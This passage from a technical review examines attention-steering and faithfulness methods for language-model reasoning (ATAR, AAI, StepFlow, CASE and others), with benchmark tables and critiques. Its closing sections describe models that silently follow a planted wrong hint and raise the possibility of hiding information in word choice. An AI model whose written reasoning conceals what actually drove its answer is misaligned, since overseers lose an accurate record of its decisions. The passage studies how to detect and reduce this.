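The harmonic mean did best of the averaging methods tested, but often by a small margin. On AQuA, Llama-3.1-8B answered only two more questions correctly with it than with the ordinary average. The advantage was larger on T4D, where the harmonic mean scored 40.0 percent and the ordinary average 36.0 percent.

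### Separating the plan from the steering

Writing a plan can help by itself, so a comparison between ATAR and ordinary chain-of-thought prompting doesn't isolate the effect of steering. The fairer comparison keeps the plan and removes the emphasis:

| Model and benchmark | Plain chain of thought | Planning alone | Planning and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 77.03% | 79.01% | 83.93% |
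| Llama-3.1-8B, AQuA | 50.79% | 53.15% | 55.51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, T4D | 26.77% | 35.28% | 40.01% |
| Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | 84.53% | 78.77% | 88.02% |
| Phi-4-mini, AQuA | 61.81% | 58.66% | 68.50% |
| Phi-4-mini, T4D | 39.54% | 38.83% | 49.47% |

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, planning added 2.0 points and steering added another 4.9. The gain from steering is about 65 more correct answers out of 1,319, too many to attribute easily to chance. But the first version of the paper reported lower scores for the same model and benchmark, 73.0 percent with planning alone and 76.7 percent with steering as well. Both scores rose between versions by more than steering added in either version, so details of the setup evidently matter a lot.

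Planning alone made Phi-4-mini worse on all three benchmarks in the table. On GSM8K, steering scored 9.3 points higher than planning alone but only 3.5 points higher than plain chain of thought. Much of the apparent benefit of steering therefore came from undoing harm caused by the plan. That harm may have occurred because the small model handled the JSON format poorly.

The full method improved on plain chain of thought for all six models on all six benchmarks. The sixth benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, averages results over several kinds of task, and scores on some of them fell. Llama-3.1-8B solved 128 of 250 logical deduction problems with ATAR, up from 67, but its score on questions about dates fell from 182 to 160 out of 250.

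Repeating the question in the prompt, which requires no access to the model's internals, sometimes worked better than ATAR. With Qwen3-30B, repetition scored 89.4 percent on T4D and 75.7 percent on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 85.6 and 74.4 percent for ATAR.

ATAR's main results also provide little evidence about attention weights, because SPA changes only the output logits. Hongxiang Zhang and colleagues report that the improvements persist when they apply the emphasis with PASTA, which does change attention weights. Those results are more relevant to whether better attention helps reasoning, but emphasizing the question and the current plan step with PASTA necessarily reduces the weight on results from earlier steps.

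All six models that used ATAR were ordinary instruction-following models. They often matched or beat reasoning models from the same families, but not on the harder MATH-500 problems, where Phi-4-mini scored 62.6 percent with ATAR and its reasoning version scored 87.8 percent without it. These experiments don't show whether steering would help a reasoning model through a much longer trace.

The extra computation slowed token generation modestly on the solutions tested, by about 10 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 23 percent for Qwen3-30B compared with plain chain of thought. Memory could be a bigger obstacle for long traces, because the masked run in SPA needs its own stored keys and values.

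### Errors that remain

Some of ATAR's successes have little to do with long contexts. In one example, a secretary "came to the analyst's office and helped her to book a flight", and the model had to say whom the secretary helped. It chose the secretary with planning alone and the analyst when steering was added. The question was a single sentence and the unsteered model made its mistake in the second step, so there was little earlier text to lose track of.

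Hongxiang Zhang and colleagues also classified a sample of the remaining errors by hand, 200 in the first version of the paper and 300 in the current one. The first sample came from AQuA and a set of causal judgment questions. In that sample, 42 percent were reasoning errors, such as treating a necessary condition as sufficient, 36.5 percent came from misunderstanding the problem, and 21.5 percent were calculation mistakes.

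The share of misunderstandings is notable because ATAR emphasizes the question throughout. In one AQuA problem, Anna can buy 5 more articles for $300 after a price cut of 15 percent, and the model has to find the new price. It assumed that she bought 6 articles in total, worked out a price of $50, and then chose $22.90 because $50 wasn't among the options. More emphasis on the question would not necessarily correct such a misreading, and might even reinforce it. (The problem itself is faulty, because the correct price is $9, which isn't an option either.)

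### Linking rule names to rule text

Logic problems often contain a list of numbered rules that the model has to apply in the right order. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) uses prompts whose worked examples refer to each rule by name. For example, a solution might apply Rule14, "If something is round then it is red", to the fact that Gary is round, when the text of Rule14 may be far back in the context. The paper's method, Attention-Aware Intervention (AAI), is meant to tie each rule's name more closely to its text.

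They first looked for heads with distinctive patterns in the attention map, where each row is a token that attends and each column is a token that receives attention:

- In an anchor head, tokens attend mostly to themselves, which produces a line along the main diagonal.
- In an aggregation head, many later tokens attend to the same earlier token, which produces a vertical line.
- In a copy head, the tokens of a repeated phrase attend in order to those of the original phrase, which produces a short diagonal line elsewhere in the map.

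To find these patterns automatically, AAI sets $H_{ij}$ to 1 if the attention weight exceeds a threshold, normally 0.04, and to 0 otherwise. The diagonal score is the share of marked cells whose neighbor one row down and one column to the right is also marked:

$$s^{\text{diagonal}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} H_{i,j}\,H_{i+1,j+1}}{\sum_{i,j} H_{i,j}}$$

If each of four tokens attends only to itself, the map has four marked cells and three diagonal pairs, for a score of 0.75. The vertical score compares each cell with the one below it, and the horizontal score compares it with the one to its right. The paper appears to swap these two formulas, since its vertical formula compares neighboring columns in the same row. The apparent swap doesn't affect the main version of AAI, which selects heads with a diagonal score above 0.3 and so includes both anchor and copy heads.

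Another problem with the vertical score is that an attention sink also produces a vertical line. Unless the calculation leaves out the first token, some of the supposed aggregation heads may be idle.

AAI then adds a mask to the attention logits *S* in the selected heads. The mask stops a rule's name from attending to the text of other rules, by setting those logits to minus infinity. For links between a name and its own rule, it adds

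$$M_{ij} = c\cdot\mathrm{median}(S) + b$$

By default, *c* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the mask adds the head's median logit. Nguyen and colleagues use the median to adapt the change to each head, since logit ranges vary between heads.

This works as intended only if the median is positive. In the four-token example, the logits are 3, 1, 0 and 2, with a median of 1.5. Adding the median to the logit of "4" raises its weight from 3 to 13 percent. If every logit were lower by 4, the original attention weights would be the same, because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, but the median would be −2.5. Adding it would reduce the weight of "4" from 3 to 0.3 percent, so the mask would weaken the link it was meant to strengthen. Using the spread of the logits instead of their median would avoid this problem.

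### Why the timing matters for AAI

Nguyen and colleagues apply AAI only while the model processes the prompt, to keep the implementation simple. The model then generates its solution with normal attention, but still uses the stored keys and values that AAI changed.

The order of the text limits what the intervention can do. In the prompts, each rule's name comes before its text, and the causal mask stops the name from attending to later tokens. The name can attend to the rule only when it reappears after the rule's text. In the worked examples, it reappears in the solutions, which are part of the prompt. For the new problem, it reappears only in the solution that the model writes, when AAI is no longer active.

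The strengthening therefore probably acts mostly on the worked examples, where it may make the link between a rule's name and its text clearer to the model. The part of the mask that blocks attention to other rules can still affect names in the new problem. AAI doesn't increase attention to anything in the model's own chain of thought.

### Small gains on logic problems

Nguyen and colleagues tested AAI on four logic benchmarks. These are the accuracies without and with the intervention, using the original prompt format:

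| Model | ProofWriter (600) | ProntoQA (500) | Logical Deduction (300) | FOLIO (204) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 79.7% → 82.5% | 99.2% → 99.4% | 88.0% → 89.7% | 69.6% → 71.1% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 65.0% → 67.5% | 92.6% → 93.0% | 51.3% → 54.3% | 64.2% → 64.2% |
| Phi-4 14B | 76.3% → 76.3% | 99.4% → 99.0% | 91.7% → 92.3% | 70.6% → 72.1% |

They also tested a more compact prompt on these benchmarks and GSM8K. Across both formats, AAI improved 23 of 27 results, left two unchanged and lowered two, with an average gain of about 1.1 points. Most gains amount to a few questions. For example, Qwen3-32B answered three more questions correctly on FOLIO with the original prompt, and OLMo-2 answered one more correctly on GSM8K. As with FAI, the consistency across these overlapping comparisons is better evidence than any one result.

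The prompt format often mattered more than the intervention. Qwen3-32B scored 88.0 percent on Logical Deduction with the original prompt and 74.7 percent with the compact one, while AAI added less than 2 points to either score. Phi-4's unchanged score on ProofWriter may reflect errors that the intervention doesn't address. Nguyen and colleagues found that many errors came from choosing the wrong rule or from a mismatch between the question and the established facts when the model gave its final answer.

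An ablation compared the main method with versions that changed aggregation heads or all heads. The main method changed 7 to 20 percent of heads, while the aggregation version usually changed 30 to 40 percent. Changing anchor and copy heads gave the most consistent improvements across models. The broader versions sometimes helped more in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but they were also more likely to lower accuracy.

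For both 32B models, all three versions beat the baseline, so much of the gain there may come from the mask rather than the choice of heads. Changing an equal number of randomly chosen heads would test this. Steering every head with PASTA was harmful, but PASTA applied a hundredfold change to all tokens outside the highlighted text. AAI changes only the links from rule names to rules, which may be why it works with a less careful choice of heads.

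## Guaranteeing earlier context a minimum share of attention

Steering methods such as PASTA change attention by a fixed amount, whatever share the chosen text already has. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) introduces InstABoost, which adds the same constant to the attention logits of the user's instructions in every head. A constant of 2 would raise text with 2 percent of a head's attention to 13 percent, and text with 30 percent to 76 percent.

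A floor avoids this problem because it changes nothing until the share falls below a minimum. StepFlow, which Xu and colleagues designed in response to Shallow Lock-in and Deep Decay, applies a floor to reasoning models during generation. Its Odds-Equal Bridge (OEB) sets the floor in the bottom quarter of the layers, and its Step Momentum Injection (SMI) passes information from each thinking step to the next in the top quarter. Neither needs retraining or a second run of the model.

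### How Odds-Equal Bridge reaches the floor

For each new token, OEB divides the earlier tokens into three groups: the current segment *S*, the context to protect *B* (the "bridge"), and everything else, *O*. While the model is thinking, *S* is the thinking so far and *B* is the question. If $p(g)$ is the share of a head's attention that goes to group *g*, and $|g|$ is the number of tokens in the group, the floor for *B* is

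$$\tau_B = \min\left(\sqrt{\frac{|B|}{|B|+|S|}},\ \tau_{\max}\right)$$

The cap $\tau_{\max}$ is 0.15 for all five models in the experiments. If $p(B)$ is below the floor, OEB raises it to $\tau_B$, keeps the share of *O* fixed, and lowers the share of *S* to $\tau_S = 1 - p(O) - \tau_B$.

Many sets of weights would satisfy these totals. OEB chooses the set *q* that is closest to the original weights *p* in KL divergence:

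$$\min_q \sum_k q_k \log\frac{q_k}{p_k} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{k\in g} q_k = \tau_g \ \text{ for each group } g$$

with $\tau_O = p(O)$. Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\mu_g$ for each group and setting the derivative to zero gives $\log(q_k/p_k) + 1 - \mu_g = 0$. The ratio $q_k/p_k$ must therefore be the same for every token in a group, and to reach the required total it must equal $\tau_g/p(g)$. Multiplying a weight by this ratio is equivalent to adding its logarithm to the logit:

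$$z'_k = z_k + \log\frac{\tau_g}{p(g)}, \qquad k \in g$$

The new shares still add up to 1, so the softmax denominator stays the same and the tokens in *O* keep their original weights.

Suppose the question has 200 tokens and the model has written 8,000 thinking tokens. The square root of the question's share of these tokens, 200/8,200, is 0.156. This is above the cap of 0.15, so the floor is 0.15.

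| Group | Share before | Logit shift | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.02 | ln 7.5 = +2.01 | 0.15 |
| Thinking | 0.83 | ln(0.70/0.83) = −0.17 | 0.70 |
| Everything else | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

Each question token now gets 7.5 times its previous weight, and each thinking token loses 16 percent.

SpotLight, an earlier method, used the same upward shift without the downward one. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) applied it to users' instructions in every layer and head, usually with a target share of 0.1. Without the downward shift, the softmax denominator grows and the share falls slightly short of the target. In the example above, the question would get 13.3 percent instead of 15. An extreme target made the output incoherent, which is a good reason to cap the minimum share.

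The second shift also makes OEB take all of the added attention from the current segment. A one-sided shift takes it from all other tokens, including the attention sink, in proportion to the attention they already had. *Inherited Heads* (2026) measured these losses in an audio language model while steering attention toward one segment of a recording. Where the steering effect leveled off, only 17 percent of the gained attention came from the other segments, and 41 percent came from the sink. With a bias of 2, 82 percent came from the other segments.

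### A nearly constant floor

The square root is supposed to make the floor depend on the lengths of the two groups, but the cap of 0.15 usually prevents this. The cap applies until the thinking is about 43 times as long as the question. For a 200-token question, that is roughly 8,700 tokens, after which the floor declines slowly to 0.11 at 16,000 tokens and 0.08 at 32,768, the models' generation limit. While the model writes the summary, the protected group is the thinking segment, which is usually much longer than the summary, so the floor stays at 0.15.

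Xu and colleagues found that accuracy varied by less than 1 point for caps from 0.1 to 0.5. The formula may explain part of this stability, because at 8,000 thinking tokens, raising the cap from 0.15 to 0.5 raises the floor only from 0.150 to 0.156.

Heads with a strong attention sink are a harder case. The paper doesn't specify which group the start token belongs to. If it belongs to *O*, and *O* has 80 percent of the attention, the thinking 19 percent and the question 1 percent, OEB cuts the thinking to 5 percent, about a quarter of what it had. If *O* has more than 85 percent, the formula gives the thinking a negative share, whose logarithm is undefined. Such heads may be common, since the first token can take most of a model's attention. If the start token instead counts as part of the question, the sink alone satisfies the floor and OEB does nothing in these heads.

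GPT-OSS-20B, one of the five models, has 24 layers that alternate between full attention and a 128-token window, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). OEB covers the bottom six layers, and in three of them the question is outside the window for nearly all of the thinking. A logit shift can't raise a share of exactly zero, so the floor can work only in the other three. The model's heads also have a learned term in the softmax denominator that lets them attend to nothing, so their weights can add up to less than 1, while OEB's formula assumes they add up to 1.

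### Which text the floor protects

The paper's main text describes OEB as preserving attention to the question and to earlier steps. The appendix defines it more narrowly, as protecting the question during thinking and the thinking segment during the summary.

While the model is still thinking, the floor never raises attention to distant thinking steps. Every thinking token belongs to *S*, whether the model wrote it a sentence ago or 7,000 tokens ago, and gets the same downward shift. Suppose step 20 of the train problem depends on the 4 hours from step 3, and a head gives step 3 a weight of 1 percent. With the shifts in the table, OEB would reduce that weight to 0.84 percent and leave the ratio between the weights of steps 3 and 19 unchanged. Shallow Lock-in involves neglect of both the question and the early thinking, but OEB directly corrects only the neglect of the question.

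During the summary, the floor raises attention to every step of the thinking by the same factor. If the thinking has 5 percent of a head's attention and step 3 has 0.2 percent, OEB triples both, to 15 and 0.6 percent. If the last few steps already had most of the attention to the thinking, they get most of the increase. Xu and colleagues don't report how often attention to the thinking falls below the floor.

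Guaranteeing older thinking steps a minimum share of attention while the model is still thinking would test more directly whether models under-use their reasoning. For example, *B* could include every step except the last ten.

### Step Momentum Injection

SMI doesn't change attention weights directly. At the boundary between two thinking steps, it averages the value vectors of the step that has just ended, $\Gamma_i$, and adds a small multiple of the average to the residual stream of the next step's first token:

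$$m = \frac{1}{|\Gamma_i|}\sum_{k\in\Gamma_i} v_k, \qquad h'_t = h_t + \alpha\, m$$

The scale *α* is 0.06 for every model. SMI adds the vector in every layer in the top quarter, after the attention heads have added their output. The vector can still affect attention in later layers, because their queries and keys are computed from the residual stream.

The average weights all tokens equally, so SMI can't pick out individual tokens the way attention can. In a 40-token step that establishes the 4 hours, the "4" contributes one fortieth of the vector, the same as a comma.

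Most of the information probably travels only one step, although the term "momentum" suggests that it builds up over many. Step 3's contribution to the first token of step 4 is only a small part of step 4's average. If steps have 30 tokens, the direct contribution is multiplied by roughly 0.06/30, or 0.002, each time it is passed on. Some of the information may still remain available, because later tokens could attend to the altered token at the start of step 4.

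The most prominent feature of Deep Decay is that the summary loses its link to the thinking segment, but SMI runs only at boundaries inside that segment. StepFlow therefore changes nothing in the deep layers while the model writes the summary. SMI can help the summary only through what it has already added to the thinking tokens.

The equation also omits the matrix by which an attention head normally multiplies its weighted sum of value vectors before adding the result to the residual stream. SMI adds the average directly. In GPT-OSS-20B the sizes don't match, because the value vectors for one token contain 512 numbers in total and the residual stream has 2,880. Some conversion must take place, but the paper doesn't describe it. Without a suitable conversion, later layers might not be able to use the vector as information about the previous step, and it would act more like a small random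 disturbance.

### Results on six benchmarks

Xu and colleagues tested StepFlow on four mathematics benchmarks (AIME 2024 and 2025, the easier AMC 2023 competition, and MATH-500), graduate-level science questions from GPQA-Diamond, and programming problems from LiveCodeBench. They ran GPT-OSS-20B at two levels of reasoning effort. The table shows accuracy in percent without and with StepFlow.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
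|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B | 54.0 → 62.5 | 39.2 → 43.8 | 82.5 → 88.0 | 92.8 → 93.8 | 49.1 → 57.6 | 37.6 → 47.1 |
| R1-distilled 14B | 69.7 → 72.1 | 50.2 → 57.7 | 87.1 → 89.7 | 93.9 → 94.2 | 59.1 → 63.1 | 53.1 → 59.9 |
| R1-distilled 32B | 72.6 → 74.5 | 54.9 → 66.7 | 93.8 → 95.3 | 94.3 → 95.6 | 62.1 → 64.5 | 57.2 → 63.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 41.8 → 47.9 | 39.1 → 46.5 | 83.9 → 90.0 | 86.2 → 89.6 | 57.1 → 64.0 | 52.4 → 62.3 |
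| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 63.4 → 66.0 | 62.0 → 69.2 | 94.2 → 95.5 | 89.2 → 90.5 | 65.2 → 70.3 | 70.0 → 79.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.0 → 57.3 | 40.0 → 48.0 | 80.0 → 91.0 | 90.6 → 92.0 | 58.1 → 63.3 | 41.4 → 50.3 |

All 36 scores rose, by an average of 5.4 points. The largest gain, which the paper highlights, is 11.8 points for the 32B distilled model on AIME 2025, or about three and a half more problems out of 30 in an average attempt. The same model gained only 1.9 points, or about half a problem, on AIME 2024, a test of the same length from the same competition. An explanation based on lost context should account for this difference, but the paper doesn't explain it.

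The paper describes the gains as largest on competition-style problems that need long reasoning chains. But averaged over the six rows, the programming benchmark, LiveCodeBench, gained the most, at 8.4 points, compared with 7.8 on AIME 2025 and 4.8 on AIME 2024. For GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort, LiveCodeBench scores rose by about 14 points on both medium and hard problems and 3.4 on easy ones. The harder problems may have gained more because they need longer reasoning, but the model had also solved 90 percent of the easy problems without StepFlow, which left little room to improve.

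StepFlow also changed the saliency maps of the AIME 2025 traces that had gone wrong. In shallow layers, thinking steps drew less on their own tokens and more on the question. This is close to what the floor imposes, so it is weak evidence of better reasoning. In deep layers, the summary drew less on itself, which is more informative because StepFlow doesn't alter those layers while the model writes the summary.

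### Where the unmodified scores came from

Many of the scores without StepFlow match figures that other groups had already published. All six for QwQ-32B-Preview are identical to those in *START* (2025), a paper on training that model to use tools. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains the same scores for the 14B and 32B distilled models on all four benchmarks the two papers share. *Light-R1* (2025) lists 54.9 percent for the 32B model on AIME 2025, the baseline for the 11.8-point gain.

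Xu and colleagues write that they used the same decoding settings and random seeds with and without StepFlow. But new runs with random sampling would be very unlikely to match so many published figures to the decimal, so at least some of these scores were probably taken from the earlier papers. The settings being compared would then differ. For example, *START* always chose the most likely token, while the StepFlow runs sampled tokens at a temperature of 0.6.

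Such differences can be as large as some of the gains. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that distilled models' scores changed by up to 3.9 points between versions of the same AIME problems that differ mainly in how they describe figures. In their tests, with 64 attempts per problem, the unmodified 32B model scored 71.8 percent on AIME 2024 and 56.6 percent on AIME 2025. Measured against their AIME 2025 score, StepFlow's gain would still be about 10 points. On GPQA-Diamond, they measured 67.4 percent for the unmodified model, compared with 64.5 percent with StepFlow, but they always listed the correct answer first, which tended to raise scores.

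The GPT-OSS results at medium effort are harder to interpret. OpenAI reports 80.0 percent for the unmodified model on AIME 2024 and 72.1 percent on AIME 2025, both higher than the scores with StepFlow. At low effort, OpenAI's figures are within about 2 points of the paper's scores for the unmodified model on these tests. Something in the paper's medium-effort setup evidently lowered the model's scores, and StepFlow may have made up for part of that loss. On GPQA-Diamond, however, StepFlow's 70.3 percent exceeds the 66.0 percent that OpenAI reports.

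### The cost in speed

Xu and colleagues estimate that StepFlow slows generation by 30 to 37 percent. The slowdown calculated from their rounded times per token is 31 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, 32 percent for QwQ and 39 percent for the 32B distilled model, which would take 320 seconds instead of 230 to generate a 10,000-token trace. OEB adds up the attention to each group for every new token in every shallow head, and this work grows with the length of the trace. SMI runs only at step boundaries, typically 50 to 200 times per trace.

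### A repaired solution and a preserved mistake

One AIME 2024 problem asks for the largest real part of a complex expression. The unmodified model correctly reduced its two terms to 300 cos *θ* − 468 sin *θ* and 24 cos *θ* + 36 sin *θ*. When it added them, it left out 36 sin *θ*, got a maximum of about 569, and eventually answered 593. With StepFlow, the model kept the term, got 324 cos *θ* − 432 sin *θ*, and gave the correct answer, 540.

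Xu and colleagues credit OEB with keeping the earlier derivation visible, but the missing term was in the model's own thinking, where OEB can only lower attention weights. SMI is a more plausible cause, since the model had written the term shortly before it needed it. Chance is another possible cause, because a model that samples its tokens often solves a problem in one attempt and fails in the next.

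The paper's other example of a repair, a question about the temperatures of two planets, is unreliable. The trace with StepFlow calculates a ratio of 0.83, which is option C, but both the trace and the answer key give option B.

The researchers also classified the AIME errors that StepFlow corrected. They attribute 38 percent to forgotten premises and 34 percent to intermediate results that the model failed to carry forward, while 10 to 14 percent were conceptual mistakes, depending on the model. This fits the idea that StepFlow restores lost information, but they don't report how common each type was among all the original errors. A second attempt without StepFlow might also correct such lapses more often than conceptual mistakes.

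StepFlow carries information forward whether or not it is correct. In one AIME 2025 problem, the model dropped an absolute value in step 3, and steps 4 to 6 built consistently on the resulting wrong constraint. According to the researchers, StepFlow preserved this wrong result more reliably. In another case, the model considered only rhombuses aligned with the axes, although the problem allowed any rotation, and its saliency map looked healthy throughout.

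## Blocking the question so that the answer depends on the reasoning

An attention intervention can also be designed to make a model's answer depend on its written reasoning, whether or not accuracy rises. This is meant to make the reasoning a better record of how the model reached its answer. StepFlow raises attention to the question while the model thinks, whereas CASE, a method from 2026, blocks attention to the question while the model writes its answer.

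### Question, reasoning and answer

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes chain-of-thought answering with three variables: the instruction *Z*, which includes the question, the reasoning *X* and the answer *Y*. In the ideal chain, *Z* → *X* → *Y*, the question affects the answer only through the reasoning. But a language model normally has both the question and the reasoning in its context when it answers, so it can also go directly from the question to the answer, *Z* → *Y*. In the train problem, it might compute the time from the distance and speed in the question and give the same answer whatever step 3 contained.

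To find out which links a model used, they changed one variable and held another fixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved in opposite ways on two tasks:

| Change | Accuracy on adding long numbers | Accuracy on GSM8K word problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 74.2% |
| Random digits in the reasoning | 76.4% | 1.8% |
| A wrong answer suggested in the instruction | 22.8% | 74.6% |

On addition problems, the model's answer depended on the instruction and hardly at all on its reasoning, whereas on word problems it depended on the reasoning. The model is long outdated, but the result shows that dependence on reasoning can vary by task within one model.

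### How CASE trains and masks

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, call reasoning faithful if the question makes no further difference to the answer once the reasoning is given:

$$p_\theta(y \mid z, x) = p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

CASE first fine-tunes the model on four versions of each training example:

| Version | Instruction | Reasoning and answer | Text the model learns to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
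| Standard | Original | Correct | Reasoning and answer |
| Counterfactual | Original | An argument for a different answer | Answer only |
| Biased | Original, plus a wrong answer attributed to an MIT professor | Correct | Answer only |
| Empty | Question removed | Correct | Answer only |

With primes for the altered versions, the loss for one example is

$$-\log p(x\mid z) - \log p(y\mid z,x) - \log p(y'\mid z,x') - \log p(y\mid z',x) - \log p(y\mid \varnothing,x)$$

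The model learns to give a wrong answer when the counterfactual reasoning supports one, but it never learns to write that reasoning. This strengthens the link from *X* to *Y* and discourages the model from correcting a mistake at the last moment.

At inference, the fine-tuned model generates its reasoning with normal attention. CASE then blocks every answer token from attending to the question, in all layers and heads. But in multiple-choice tasks the answer options stay visible, and in true/false tasks the mask covers only 80 percent of the question's tokens, because the model needs some access to the statement it is judging.

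### Faithfulness scores and accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on easy science questions (ARC-Easy) and true/false questions (StrategyQA). The last three columns give the share of answers that changed after each edit. By the paper's criteria, faithful reasoning should produce high values in the first two of these columns and a low value in the third.

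| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Reasoning replaced by dots | Reasoning replaced by an argument for another answer | Question changed, reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, unmodified | 92.2% | 4.2% | 96.2% | 35.8% |
| ARC-Easy, training only | 94.6% | 7.8% | 99.4% | 23.0% |
| ARC-Easy, mask only | 93.4% | 61.0% | 96.8% | 1.8% |
| ARC-Easy, both | 94.4% | 63.6% | 97.6% | 0.2% |
| StrategyQA, unmodified | 60.8% | 70.8% | 61.2% | 38.2% |
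| StrategyQA, training only | 71.8% | 32.6% | 99.2% | 22.6% |
| StrategyQA, mask only | 61.0% | 70.6% | 63.6% | 47.0% |
| StrategyQA, both | 76.6% | 93.0% | 83.4% | 48.0% |

The paper combines these three measures with a fourth, which cuts the reasoning short, into a score between 0 and 1. The average score across the 12 model-dataset pairs rose from 0.46 for the unmodified models to 0.69 with CASE, and average accuracy rose from 70.3 to 74.9 percent. CASE had the best score on all 12 pairs, beating the strongest competing method by an average of 37 percent. The accuracy gain seems to come mainly from the fine-tuning, since the mask alone lowered the R1-distilled model's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, from 72.8 to 66.6 percent.

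Part of the higher faithfulness score follows from the design. Once the mask blocks the question, replacing the reasoning with dots leaves the model little to answer from, so its answer is likely to change. The unmodified model may have been able to reach the same answer with or without its reasoning, so its 4.2 percent doesn't show that it ignored the reasoning.

The dots test is even harder to interpret on true/false questions. Guessing would change about half the answers, but with CASE, 93 percent of Llama's answers and 99.8 percent of Qwen3-8B's changed. The models must have consistently reversed their answers or, more likely, often failed to give valid ones, and the test would count those failures as faithfulness.

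Changing the question while keeping the reasoning is more informative. CASE almost eliminated the effect of this change on ARC-Easy, but increased it for two of the three models on StrategyQA.

### What the mask leaves open

Wang and colleagues prove that a mask over the whole instruction removes the direct path, in the sense that

$$p^{\text{mask}}(y \mid z, h_X) = p^{\text{mask}}(y \mid h_X)$$

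Here $h_X$ stands for the internal states at the reasoning tokens, which contain more information than the words *x*. The model computed these states while it could still attend to the question, so they can still carry information from the question to the answer indirectly. In the train problem, the states at step 5 could pass on the 240 kilometers even if the text of that step doesn't mention them. The paper acknowledges this and counts such information as part of the path through the reasoning.

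Indirect routes like this can make a direct block almost ineffective. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) blocked attention to the question and the answer from the position where a model states its confidence. Only about 10 percent of responses changed, no more than in a control condition. An intermediate position had already gathered the information, and blocking that position's attention to the answer did disrupt the stated confidence.

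In the CASE experiments, too, the question seems to have influenced the answer despite the mask. When the mask covered the whole question in StrategyQA, changing the question but not the reasoning changed 65 percent of Llama's answers, compared with 23 percent without a mask. Random sampling can't explain the 65 percent. The model's original answers were 71.4 percent correct, so two independent answers drawn from the same probabilities would differ at most 49 percent of the time (1 − 0.714²). If the test ran as described, the new question must have reached the answer through the states of later tokens. Full masking also made the answer depend less on the written reasoning. The effect of replacing that reasoning with an argument for another answer fell from 99 percent without a mask to 75 percent with the full mask. Wang and colleagues attribute this decline to the model losing track of the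 statement it had to judge.

Because multiple-choice options are exempt from the mask, information can also travel from the question to the answer without passing through the reasoning. The options come after the question, so their tokens can attend to it, and the answer tokens can attend to the options. The proof doesn't apply here because it assumes that the mask covers the whole instruction.

Deleting the question and processing the reasoning again as plain text would close both routes. Wang and colleagues tried this and got a combined score of 0.374 on ARC-Easy, compared with 0.646 for masking. That comparison looks unreliable, because the model kept its answer 63 percent of the time when the question was deleted and the reasoning replaced by dots, which should have left it only the options to go on. The question was probably still present in some tests.

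In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained models under this stricter rule, where they predict the answer from the reasoning text alone. Compared with similar training that left the question visible, accuracy was lower on GSM8K (57.1 versus 63.3 percent) and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (55.5 versus 68.7 percent), but slightly higher on ARC-Challenge (79.9 versus 78.6 percent). A model could still hide information in its choice of words, but the reasoning Llama wrote for GSM8K also helped other models, including the much weaker GPT-2, predict the answers, which suggests that it was not a private code.

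### Changing the training instead of the running model

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use masks and related methods only during training, so the finished model runs with ordinary attention. They set three requirements for faithful reasoning:

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning contains enough information to predict the answer.
- **Completeness:** once the reasoning is known, the question adds almost nothing to the prediction.
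- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

They measure sufficiency by the uncertainty $H_q(Y \mid X)$ of a separate model *q* that sees only the reasoning. For the other two, they take the size $g_t$ of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to each token's embedding, and compare the shares that fall on the question and on the reasoning:

$$\text{question share} = \frac{\sum_{t\in Z} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}, \qquad \text{reasoning share} = \frac{\sum_{t\in X} g_t}{\sum_t g_t}$$

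A low question share indicates completeness and a high reasoning share indicates necessity. The question share includes influence that travels through the internal states of the reasoning tokens, so it can reflect influence through the route that CASE leaves open. But both shares depend on the lengths of the question and the reasoning. If every token had the same gradient and the question had 200 tokens, extending the reasoning from 1,000 to 3,000 tokens would raise the reasoning share from 83 to 94 percent (ignoring the answer's tokens).

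To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 percent of cases and the 14B R1-distilled model in 54.3 percent. The uncertainty and gradient measures also ranked Qwen as more faithful. An alternative measure of necessity, based on blocking the answer's attention to the reasoning, ranked them in the opposite order. With only two models, though, a measure has an even chance of getting the order right by chance.

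They then tried four changes to reinforcement learning. All four leave the model's sampled attempts and rewards alone and alter only how the weights are updated:

- The update mask blocks attention from the answer to the question while the update is computed.
- The gradient mask keeps that attention but stops gradients from passing through it.
- CoT Gradient lets only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to changes in the weights.
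- FACT disturbs the question's internal vectors, which discourages the model from relying on them.

In the arithmetic experiment, each problem came with a guess attributed to a professor, which was right 75 percent of the time. Ordinary training taught a 1B Gemma model to follow wrong guesses but seldom mention them. All four methods made the guess appear in the reasoning much more often, and CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong. The measure of mentions is lenient because it counts any reasoning that contains the guessed number, which is also the model's answer when it follows the guess.

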